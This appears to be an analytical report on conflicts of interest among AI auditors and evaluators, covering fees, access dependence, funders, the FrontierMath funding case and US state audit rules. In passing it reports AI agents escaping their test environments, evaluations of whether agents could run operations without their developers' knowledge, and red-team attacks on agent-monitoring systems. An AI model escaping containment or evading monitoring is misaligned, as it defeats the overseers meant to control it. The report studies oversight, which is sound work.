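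In Illinois, the order of events makes such a statement difficult. The auditor signs the report and gives it to the developer, which then has 30 days to redact and publish it. The auditor can't vouch in the signed report for cuts the developer hasn't made yet, and the developer's confidentiality requirements might prevent the auditor from commenting afterwards. Before starting work, an auditor who wants to vouch for the published version would have to negotiate the right to see it and to say publicly whether the redactions matter.

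## What counts as a conflict of interest for an AI evaluator?

When an auditor says that a redaction was unimportant, readers need to know what might have influenced that judgement. A conflict of interest is a fact about the auditor's situation and doesn't prove that a finding is biased. A tester who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if she reports every failure of its model.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

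An actual conflict exists while the auditor is doing the work. A tester who owns shares in the developer whose model she is testing has one, because a damaging report could cost her money. A potential conflict would become actual if something plausible happened. If her firm didn't yet test that developer's models, her shares would create only a potential conflict until the firm assigned her to test them. In an apparent conflict, outsiders have reason to suspect a bias that the auditor doesn't have. For example, a developer might call an evaluator its "partner" in a press release when the evaluator has only bought access at the public price.

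IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, makes a similar distinction. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor had lost its objectivity. This imagined third party knows the relevant facts and weighs them impartially, but doesn't have to be an accountant. The test protects auditors from wild accusations and stops them from clearing themselves just because they feel impartial.

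Readers of AI audits often can't apply this test because evaluators' contracts with developers are usually confidential. The evaluator in the press release could end the suspicion by publishing what it paid. MIT (2025) advises its researchers, "When in doubt-disclose," and its policy covers both conflicts and the appearance of conflicts.

Organisations, as well as people, can have conflicts of interest. Arbor Research's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) treats organisational conflicts separately from financial and personal ones. The distinction matters most when a firm tries to resolve a conflict. It can replace a tester who owns shares in the developer, but if the firm itself earns a third of its income from the developer, every colleague has the same conflict. A declaration that covers only the staff on the audit, which is all the Illinois law expressly requires, would not reveal the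 firm's conflict.

People can also have conflicts through their families. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy* (2025) requires staff to disclose the significant financial interests of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. A rule like this would cover a tester whose husband holds stock options in a developer, but not one whose sister runs the developer's safety team, even though the sister might have more to lose from an unfavorable report.

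### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

The accountants' code sorts threats to independence into five categories. These categories also suit AI evaluators, because they describe how a tie can distort judgement, whatever the auditor is examining.

| Threat | How it distorts judgement | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the auditor | A testing firm hopes that the developer will hire it again for the next model |
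| Self-review | The auditor relies on earlier work by itself or a colleague without assessing it properly | A firm tests safeguards that its own engineers helped design |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position so strongly that it loses objectivity | An evaluator that campaigned with a developer for a safety standard checks whether the developer meets it |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or too accepting | An evaluator who has worked beside a safety team for a year accepts its excuse for a missing record |
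| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | A developer hints that it will end early access if a report calls its safeguards weak |

One arrangement can create several threats. Suppose an embedded evaluator likes her colleagues at the developer, suggested some of the safeguards she now has to test, and knows that her employer's contract is up for renewal. Familiarity, self-review and self-interest would all push her towards a favourable report. Under the code, accountants must consider the combined effect of such threats.

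Every example in the table would make a model or a company look safer than it is. AI evaluators also have ties that could lead them to overstate risk. They may own shares in a rival developer, depend on donors who fear AI, or have publicly predicted disaster. The code defines advocacy as promoting the position of a client or employer, so anyone who adapts it for AI should extend the definition to political campaigns for or against regulation.

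The code also warns accountants about unconscious bias, which can arise without any outside tie. One form is automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Evaluators are exposed to this bias when they leave much of their analysis to AI agents, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face incident.

### Fees and free computing

A fee gives an evaluator a reason to keep the client happy, which usually encourages reassuring findings. The fee can occasionally encourage alarming ones, because an evaluator that reports a serious problem may be able to sell the client more tests.

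Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and says that it generally asks for the market price, at least until the field develops better ways of paying for evaluations. It turns down work if the payment depends on the outcome or the work would misrepresent its research. It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes staff with a financial interest in such an organisation from the evaluation.

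These rules, like the Illinois ban on payments tied to results, still leave Apollo with the hope of another contract. How much that matters depends on the share of Apollo's income that comes from each developer, and those figures aren't in the published norms. A firm that would lose 3% of its income if a client left risks less by being blunt than one that would lose half.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that METR puts independence and trustworthiness first but has to compete with the laboratories for staff. METR therefore needs generous donors. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money, METR can risk offending any single developer. Few other evaluators could raise as much, so Apollo's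 policy is easier to copy, even though METR's removes more of the financial pressure.

METR says on its website that it uses "significant free tokens" from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens used to test the supplier's own model are a form of access, but tokens used for unrelated research or writing software save METR money, so they are in effect a donation. An evaluator that came to rely on free tokens would have a reason to avoid quarrels with the supplier. METR's general statement doesn't give the tokens' yearly value, so readers can't tell how large it is relative to METR's budget.

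### Fear of losing access

METR can replace a lost donor, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator that fears losing such access has an incentive to write a more reassuring report, and it can do so without changing any numbers, for example by choosing milder words or dropping a minor criticism.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge, provides unusually direct evidence of this. As in its Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relations with companies affected its judgement calls, and here it also affected the design of the exercise. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly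 defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Dropping weak and irrelevant claims is good practice if the evaluator applies the same standard to flattering and unflattering claims. If it drops only the unflattering ones, the report will be more favorable than the evidence supports, even if every remaining sentence is true.

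METR also let each company withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that expected a bad result could therefore have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it had taken part. One reader commented on the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms were better than those it had accepted before. The companies could not veto the public report, though some had been able to veto reports on earlier evaluations. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

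METR has also criticised a developer that gives it access. In May 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). METR had received non-public material from Anthropic, but concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic didn't cut METR off, and METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that autumn. This counts against the idea that METR has to please developers to keep its access, though it doesn't show how another company would react, or how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

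### Shares, past jobs and future jobs

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a financial incentive to report reassuring results about that developer's models and alarming results about its rivals' models. Apollo's published rule on financial interests covers only the organisation being evaluated, so it would not expressly exclude a tester who owned shares in that organisation's main competitor.

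The size and type of the holding matter as well. If a tester owns $200,000 of a developer's shares, and her report delays a product and cuts the share price by 5%, she loses $10,000. If she instead has $200,000 in a pension fund that keeps 5% of its money in the developer, she loses $500. ETR's policy counts mutual funds and retirement funds as financial interests alongside shares and options, but few people would change a finding for $500. If the tester disclosed only that she had "a financial interest", readers couldn't tell which kind of holding she had or how much she stood to lose.

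Former employees of developers are valuable evaluators because they know where problems tend to be. But they may trust old colleagues too much, judge them too harshly if they left on bad terms, or still own shares in the company. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. He now argues that the companies "write their own rules" for outside testing. His years at OpenAI make him better informed about this, but if he assesses OpenAI or a competitor, readers have reason to ask whether he is biased for or against it.

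An evaluator's hope of a future job is harder to detect because it leaves no record. Kahn reports that people with the rare mix of skills AI auditing requires often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. A tester who wants to work for a company has a reason to be agreeable, but she may also want to impress its managers by finding a flaw their own staff missed. Her ambition could therefore improve her technical testing but make her more lenient when she judges the company's management.

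### When an evaluator sells a test to the company it measures

The best-documented conflict in this field involves FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024 as a set of new problems, kept unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. The next month, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored 25.2% on the test, where the previous best was 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI featured the result in its marketing.

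OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

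Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the test in November and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. In a new version of its paper on 20 December, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many did not know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that people should have known before agreeing to contribute how a company might use their work.

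Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the post (also reported in Fortune, 2025). He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of its funding and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch could have told all the contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, without naming the company, but it told only some of them. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsors and data access from the start.

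OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on FrontierMath left a large gap. Several commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring each experimental model and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI could do this while its rivals could not, which would make a comparison between their models unfair even if OpenAI kept its promise.

Besiroglu wrote as though the 50 problems meant to provide an independent check already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that they were still in development. The mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

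None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The ties would tend to raise a model's score on a mathematics test, but on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could use the same access to lower the score and make the model look safer. OpenAI also commissioned harder problems from Epoch afterwards, and a supplier that hopes for more orders has a reason to defend its customer's results.

### Evaluators that judge their own work

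Auditors now check a kind of safety policy that METR helped to invent. METR acknowledges that it prototyped the approach, in which developers plan their safeguards around their models' measured abilities, and that many developers have adopted policies based on it. If METR audited whether a company had followed such a policy, the self-review threat would be small, because METR didn't write the company's records. The threat would be much larger if METR assessed whether such policies work, because a negative finding would count against its own idea. That would bias METR towards reassurance about the approach, though not necessarily about a particular company.

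METR also works repeatedly with the same developers. Its list of updates shows five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the same period, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, so working closely with the staff did not stop them from finding fault. But if METR later evaluates the repaired systems, it will be assessing fixes for problems it found and perhaps advised on, and it may again miss what it overlooked the first time.

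Irregular, the commercial testing firm, is in a more awkward position. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress began asking how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from their environments during security testing. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that 22 representatives signed the letter to Anthropic. In the letter, published by the Office of Representative Casar, they asked why Irregular, Anthropic's "evaluation partner", had not detected the incidents. They also asked how Irregular logged and monitored its tests, whether Anthropic had helped design or review those arrangements, and whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of Irregular's environment.

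In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, a question Anthropic did not address in its first response. The representatives put their questions to Anthropic, so the exchange contains the client's account of Irregular's work, not Irregular's own.

If Irregular investigated these incidents, it would have to judge its own test environment and its own failure to notice. It could protect its reputation by treating the escape as minor, which would bias its findings towards reassurance, or towards alarm by describing the models as so capable that no reasonable precautions would have contained them. Anthropic, by contrast, has an incentive to blame the test environment, because a badly configured test is less damaging to it than a model that breaks out of a good one. If Anthropic did review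 the logging arrangements, it couldn't assess them independently either.

### Funders and convictions

A donor can influence an evaluator without giving any instructions if the evaluator expects to need another donation. The direction of that influence depends on what the donor wants. Someone who has invested in one developer benefits if an evaluator is lenient with that company or hard on its competitors. David Sacks made this kind of objection to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors. A donor who wants stricter laws benefits from alarming findings about all developers.

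Brundage's non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has funders with several such interests. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names most of the funders and states that no single donor provides a majority of the money. The funders include Fathom, which was behind an early version of California's SB 813, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees the value of audits for checking compliance with standards it is writing. Both funders could gain if governments and businesses came to see auditing as essential, so both have a reason to welcome research that concludes it is.

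AVERI also takes donations from former employees of frontier AI companies and from current employees who are not executives. Brundage defended this to Kahn, saying these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since an employee who wanted to protect the company from scrutiny would be unlikely to fund its critics. But the donors may also own shares in those companies, and AVERI hasn't named the donors or the companies. By contrast, METR's *Why donate?* states that METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

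These ties matter more now than they did at AVERI's launch in January 2026, when Brundage described it as a think tank that planned some pilot projects but wasn't trying to become an auditor. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one such project, a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that AVERI reported on in August. Google DeepMind is one of five developers that had offered AVERI free computing credits, and readers can't tell whether any of AVERI's donors work there. The test's design limited Google's influence, because only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run.

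An evaluator's beliefs can bias its work even without a financial incentive. METR states publicly that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Staff who believe this may choose tests that look for such dangers and read an ambiguous result as a warning. Someone who has publicly predicted that AI will be harmless may be tempted to do the opposite. The accountants' code calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief.

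Excluding everyone with a strong view would leave very few competent evaluators, because people who study a danger for years usually form an opinion about it. Their findings offer some evidence of whether those opinions bias their work. For example, METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but lacked the means to make them highly robust. An organisation determined to cause alarm could have left out the second finding.

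### Would public bodies be more independent?

Governments could avoid many of these ties by evaluating the models themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing arrangements in nine settings, including nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, medical software and company accounts. They argue that auditors chosen by the company they examine have a reason to be lenient so that it will choose them again. Auditors appointed by a public authority also want to keep their position, but they do so by satisfying the authority with good work. A public body doesn't need to win the contract, and it has to answer to the public.

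Public audits can be slower and less flexible, so Stein and colleagues don't recommend them for everything. They first ask how critical an audit is, which depends on the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking the company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. They then ask who has the skills, staff and access to do the audit efficiently. For example, government bodies regulate nuclear cybersecurity closely because a failure could be catastrophic. Radio devices are numerous, less dangerous and easier to test, so private parties do most of the checking.

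For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in evaluations of critical risks that require grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and simpler black-box tests under public supervision. A government would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU, many of them technical specialists. Such specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

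The comparison shows that governments tend to be more involved where the stakes are high, but not that their audits were more accurate. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness directly. They also describe the independence of each kind of auditor in idealised terms, and note that in practice many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts because they also work as consultants.

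Public evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, because they answer to politicians. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would test frontier models for risks to national security. On 12 June, the same department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators complained that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, and questioned its process and transparency. A tester whose department has just restricted a model has a reason to find it dangerous, since that finding would support the restriction.

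The same tester could also feel pressure to find very little. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in August President Trump accused lawmakers of wanting to regulate the AI industry "out of business". An alarming result from a government agency that week would have supported the case for laws he opposed. This isn't evidence that CAISI has distorted a test, and its director, Chris Fall, has called independent and rigorous measurement essential. But the agency can't claim independence from the administration as it can from the companies.

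Public bodies may also fear losing access. Fall described CAISI's arrangements with developers as "industry collaborations", and a company can withdraw from a collaboration more easily than from a legal duty. A law giving the agency a right to test the models would remove that fear but leave the agency just as exposed to pressure from the politicians who set its budget and appoint its director.

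## How should conflicts be managed and reported?

Government testers, non-profits and commercial firms all have ties that could bias their work, so an auditor needs a way to handle conflicts of interest before starting an audit. The Illinois General Assembly requires an audit report to describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts, but sets no standard for those procedures. An auditor who only asks staff once a year whether they feel impartial could comply by describing that procedure accurately.

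### A procedure for handling conflicts

A sound procedure would have six steps.

1. Before joining an audit, staff declare their interests in the developer and its main rivals. These include shares and options, recent jobs, job offers, grants, and the holdings and jobs of close family. The organisation declares its own income from each developer, along with its free services, investors, donors and business partners.
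2. Staff update their declarations when something changes. If the developer's recruiter calls a tester during the audit, she reports it that day, even if she turned the job down.
3. Someone outside the audit team, whose pay doesn't depend on winning the contract, decides which interests matter.
4. The organisation refuses the work, removes the person, requires a sale of holdings, imposes a cooling-off period or adds an independent reviewer.
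5. It records the facts, the decision, the reasons and who decided.
6. The audit report states which conflicts remain and what the organisation did about them.

The third step is difficult for small organisations, where the founder may have both negotiated the contract and supervised the testers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a small evaluator may rely on written protocols and conflict declarations instead of a compliance department. Someone still needs to read the declarations, and a firm of six people could ask an outside director to do this.

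How an audit firm should handle a conflict of interest depends on who has it. If a tester's brother runs the developer's safety team, the firm can replace her, as long as it also keeps her away from the drafts. If the conflict is the firm director's, any replacement will still report to the director, so the firm may have to refuse the work. The firm should also refuse if it depends heavily on the developer's money.

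Selling shares removes the financial interest, but the tester should sell before she sees anything confidential, since a later sale could amount to insider trading. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that people who received shares while working for an AI company usually have to wait before they can sell them. A cooling-off period may weaken someone's loyalty to former colleagues, but it doesn't remove their financial interest in shares they still own.

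An independent reviewer is most useful when a tester's conflict is too small to justify removing them, or when nobody else has the skills to replace them. The reviewer needs access to the evidence as well as the draft, because someone who reads only the draft may notice an overstated conclusion but won't know about a damaging log that the tester left out.

### Conflicts that disclosure cannot cure

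Disclosing a conflict of interest helps when readers can adjust for it. Readers who know that an evaluator earns 4% of its income from a developer can treat its more generous judgements with some caution. But if the evaluator would have lost its whole fee by reporting a failure, readers can't work out what it would have reported otherwise. Auditors should refuse a fee on those terms, even if they would disclose it.

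The same is true when an auditor checks its own work, when the developer controls the auditing organisation, and when the contract lets the developer delete unfavourable findings. In each case, the report may be missing information that readers cannot get from any declaration of interests.

Selling other services to the same client can be just as damaging. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. US law has since barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that evaluators should not sell advice or repair work to companies they evaluate. Goodfire's role at OpenAI, which includes helping to fix the faults it finds, would be hard to reconcile with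 that rule if OpenAI pays for the work and also presents Goodfire as an independent assessor.

An auditor's fear of losing access is harder to manage than other conflicts because changing staff or returning a fee doesn't remove it. If every auditor with this fear refused to work, almost no outsiders would have access to the companies. Disclosing the fear is better than staying silent about it, but only a legal right of access would remove the problem.

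### Safeguards that evaluators and researchers have proposed

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Unlike the Illinois clause on conflicts, their proposal isn't limited to staff. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing in either direction. California's final law has one only for people who leave a developer to become auditors.

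Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every auditor insisted on the same access and the same right to publish, a developer couldn't reward the one that accepted less, but it could still choose the most lenient auditor. To catch lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

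Kalkar and colleagues add that the overseeing body should not carry out evaluations itself, because that would create another conflict of interest. According to their survey of legislation, a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models, license private evaluators. This is roughly the arrangement they warn against, since CAISI would be judging organisations that do the same work and whose findings might contradict its own.

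Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations, announced a standard for independent evaluations at its public launch. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the AEF-1 standard, to which METR staff contributed, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

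Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues report it, anyone who directly holds equity in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should step aside from the evaluation. The rule sets no minimum, so nobody has to argue about whether $2,000 of shares is enough to influence a tester. The word "direct" suggests that the rule leaves out pension funds. Like Apollo's rule, it doesn't expressly cover shares in a rival, so an evaluator who adopts AEF-1 should ask about those separately.

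AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators helped write the rules they would follow. Public authorities may set firmer rules. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that external evaluators should have under the EU's Code of Practice.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Many conflicts of interest arise from the auditor's fee, so several researchers have looked for ways to keep the company that pays it from choosing the auditor.

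| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | The developer | Ties the cost to the company that creates the risk | The auditor wants the next contract |
| A pooled fund pays | The fund's administrator | No single client can reward or punish the auditor | Companies may stop contributing to a voluntary fund |
| A regulator assigns the auditor and the developer pays | The regulator | The auditor has to satisfy the regulator | Political pressure; the regulator needs expertise |
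| Philanthropy pays | The evaluator and developer agree to work together | The evaluator doesn't need the developer's money | Donors' aims; uncertain income |

The main argument against letting developers choose and pay their auditors comes from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and how investors ended up relying on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages. An AI developer has fewer auditors to choose from, but it has the same incentive to look for a favorable one.

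Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they estimated this at $10–50 million per company, based on yearly spending of $19–100 billion. If Brundage and colleagues are right that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, even the smallest contribution would pay for several. The money therefore looks sufficient, but it is harder to decide who should control it.

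The two proposals differ on how the fund should be run and paid for. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it with input from industry and civil society, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the first money. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both companies and evaluators from governing the fund and have legislators make contributions compulsory. They point to the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing content. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into the trust, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

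A compulsory fund creates better incentives, but it needs a law that no state has passed. Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside part of the money to repeat disputed evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto the repeats. Auditors would then know that someone who doubted their work might have it checked for free.

In British finance, the Financial Conduct Authority can already require a "skilled person" to review a firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. Who makes the appointment matters more than who pays, because only appointment by the regulator prevents the firm from choosing someone lenient.

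Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, despite METR's recent success in raising money. Evaluators who rely on donations can at least reduce the risk by having several donors. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluation body depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

None of these arrangements guarantees access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe a developer's models risk losing access and facing legal threats.

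### How the Illinois and California rules apply to four cases

Suppose that in 2029 an auditor is checking whether a large developer followed its frontier AI framework, and both the Illinois act and California's AB 1405 apply. The auditor isn't an accounting firm, which California would allow to follow its own profession's independence rules.

In the first case, a firm audits a control that it designed, such as the system for approving internal use of new models. Under the California text published by CalMatters, an auditor may not evaluate a control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company, and the ban has no time limit. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the firm only recommended a design and the company's engineers built something different. Someone would have to decide whether the firm's contribution was material.

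The ban also covers an "assessment" that the auditor developed for the company. This could affect organisations that both test models and audit companies. If a developer relied on a firm's biological weapons test to justify a release, the firm probably couldn't later audit whether that test was adequate.

Illinois has no express rule against self-review, but its act requires an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards. The state could argue that a firm cannot independently audit its own design. The financial-interest rule would apply only if the firm still had a stake, such as a yearly royalty on the system. Otherwise, the firm might assign different staff to the audit and report that none of them had a conflict.

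In the second case, a tester left the developer's safety team eight months ago. California bars her from the audit for another four months if her old job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. She clearly can't join if she helped set the danger thresholds in the framework, but she probably can if she worked on filters for abusive language and the audit concerns the theft of models.

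California nearly adopted a simpler rule. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes committee amendments to "further restrict the revolving door", and one draft of the bill barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, regardless of what they had worked on. The final wording lets more experts take part, but it also leads to arguments over what is material.

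After 12 months, she could join the audit team unless some other interest impaired her independence. It is less certain whether she could then assess thresholds she had written herself. The self-review ban covers the auditor's own work, and may not cover work she did as the developer's employee if "auditor" means only the registered firm. The firm should keep her off that part of the audit anyway.

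Illinois has no cooling-off period, so she could start immediately. The report would have to include her name and any conflict of interest. The act doesn't define "conflict of interest", but an auditor would struggle to argue that having left the team under examination eight months earlier isn't one.

In the third case, an auditor's husband owns shares in the developer. Illinois prohibits a financial interest between the developer and the "third party" it hires. If the auditor works alone, she is the third party, but the act doesn't specify whether her husband's shares count as her interest. If she works for a large firm, the firm is the third party, and the prohibition probably doesn't cover her husband's shares. The firm's report should still disclose them as a staff member's conflict of interest.

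California prohibits any interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Shares worth half the couple's savings would very likely meet that test, and shares worth $500 probably wouldn't. AB 1405 sets no threshold, doesn't mention families, and doesn't require the report to disclose the shares if the auditor decides they don't matter. The clearest rule is in AEF-1, under which the auditor steps aside.

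The texts leave the most doubt about the fourth case, a non-profit that receives free computing credits from the developer. The non-profit doesn't own any part of the developer, so on a narrow reading of the Illinois act it has no financial interest. On a broader reading, an organisation that relies on credits for much of its research has an interest in pleasing the developer. The developer clearly couldn't make the credits depend on the results of the audit, but it could decide not to renew them. The credits also go to the organisation rather than its staff, so the clause on staff conflicts wouldn't necessarily require the report to disclose them.

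California allows reasonable compensation for an audit, and credits used to run the audit's tests may qualify. Credits for other research are harder to defend as compensation, and whether they impair independence would depend largely on their value. For a non-profit with a budget of $10 million, credits worth $50,000 equal 0.5% of the budget, and credits worth $2 million equal 20%. METR's *Featured Research* mentions free tokens that serve both purposes. A non-profit that receives such credits should publish their value, separate those it used for the audit from the rest, and turn down any that it couldn't do without.

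### Embedded evaluators

Conflicts are hard to manage for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026, because the access that makes them useful also brings them close to the people they assess. An evaluator who starts with no conflicts to declare might face a serious familiarity threat a year later.

The usual way to keep assessors from becoming too familiar with a company is to rotate them. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors who work with a single AI company to move on after a set period, and compare this with the rules for auditing listed companies in the UK. But moving people too often wastes their knowledge. If an evaluator needs three months to learn how a company works, that takes up half of a six-month posting but only an eighth of a two-year one. An organisation could replace half the team each year, so that newcomers can learn from colleagues who know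 the company, and can question habits those colleagues no longer notice.

The organisation could also have embedded staff collect records and run tests, then have a colleague who had never worked at the developer draw the conclusions. That colleague would need access to the same records, because otherwise the embedded staff could shape the result by choosing what to pass on.

Embedded evaluators should report any problem they find straight away, but if they design the repair, someone else should test it. Their own employer should decide their pay and promotions, and they should receive no shares or bonuses from the developer. If their work counted as a covered audit in California, they couldn't negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. A cooling-off period afterwards, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, would help prevent evaluators from using a long posting to win a job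 with the developer.

These measures deal with individuals, so they would do little about Accenture's conflict at Anthropic. Accenture could replace every evaluator each year and still have a large business partnership with the company. A different problem is that OpenAI can approve individual assessors, so it could turn away people with a reputation for being difficult. Reports from embedded teams should state how many proposed members the developer rejected and what reasons it gave.

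Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical of the arrangement. They see disputes over publication as an early threat to the evaluators' independence, and argue that working on the developers' terms will narrow the questions evaluators ask. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and want more attention to AI in everyday use, so they may gain if money moves away from embedded work. Their point about publication is still good. Embedded teams are well placed to find problems, but the public has little reason to rely on their reassurances unless someone outside the company can examine the evidence and publish any disagreement.

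### Naming staff when experts are scarce

Readers can check an auditor's staff for undisclosed ties only if they know who the staff are. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure because they have more to lose. Forum AI sells evaluations by well-known experts, so this is partly an advertisement, and such experts may want to stay on good terms with prominent companies. The argument is more convincing for the person who signs the report than for a junior tester with little say over the conclusions.

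Publishing names carries risks too. Some testers know how to get a model to help with a weapon or how a developer protects its models. Criminals and foreign intelligence services could use a published list to find people to approach, and so could the developers' recruiters.

A reasonable compromise would be to name the audit's leaders and everyone with authority over its conclusions in the report, and give the full list of names to a regulator. For other staff, the report could give their roles and any conflicts but not their names. It could also state that a tester's close relative owns shares worth $10,000–50,000 without identifying the relative. In a team of three, readers might guess who was being described, so small teams can't promise much anonymity.

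Illinois doesn't clearly allow this compromise, because the report must list the personnel involved. The developer may redact the published version to protect public safety or comply with other laws, but not for privacy alone. An auditor who feared for a tester's safety would be in the awkward position of asking the company under audit to remove the name.

The shortage of experts also limits how strictly auditors can exclude people with ties to developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Many of these people share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Banning every such connection could leave an audit team independent but without the expertise to understand the systems it audits.

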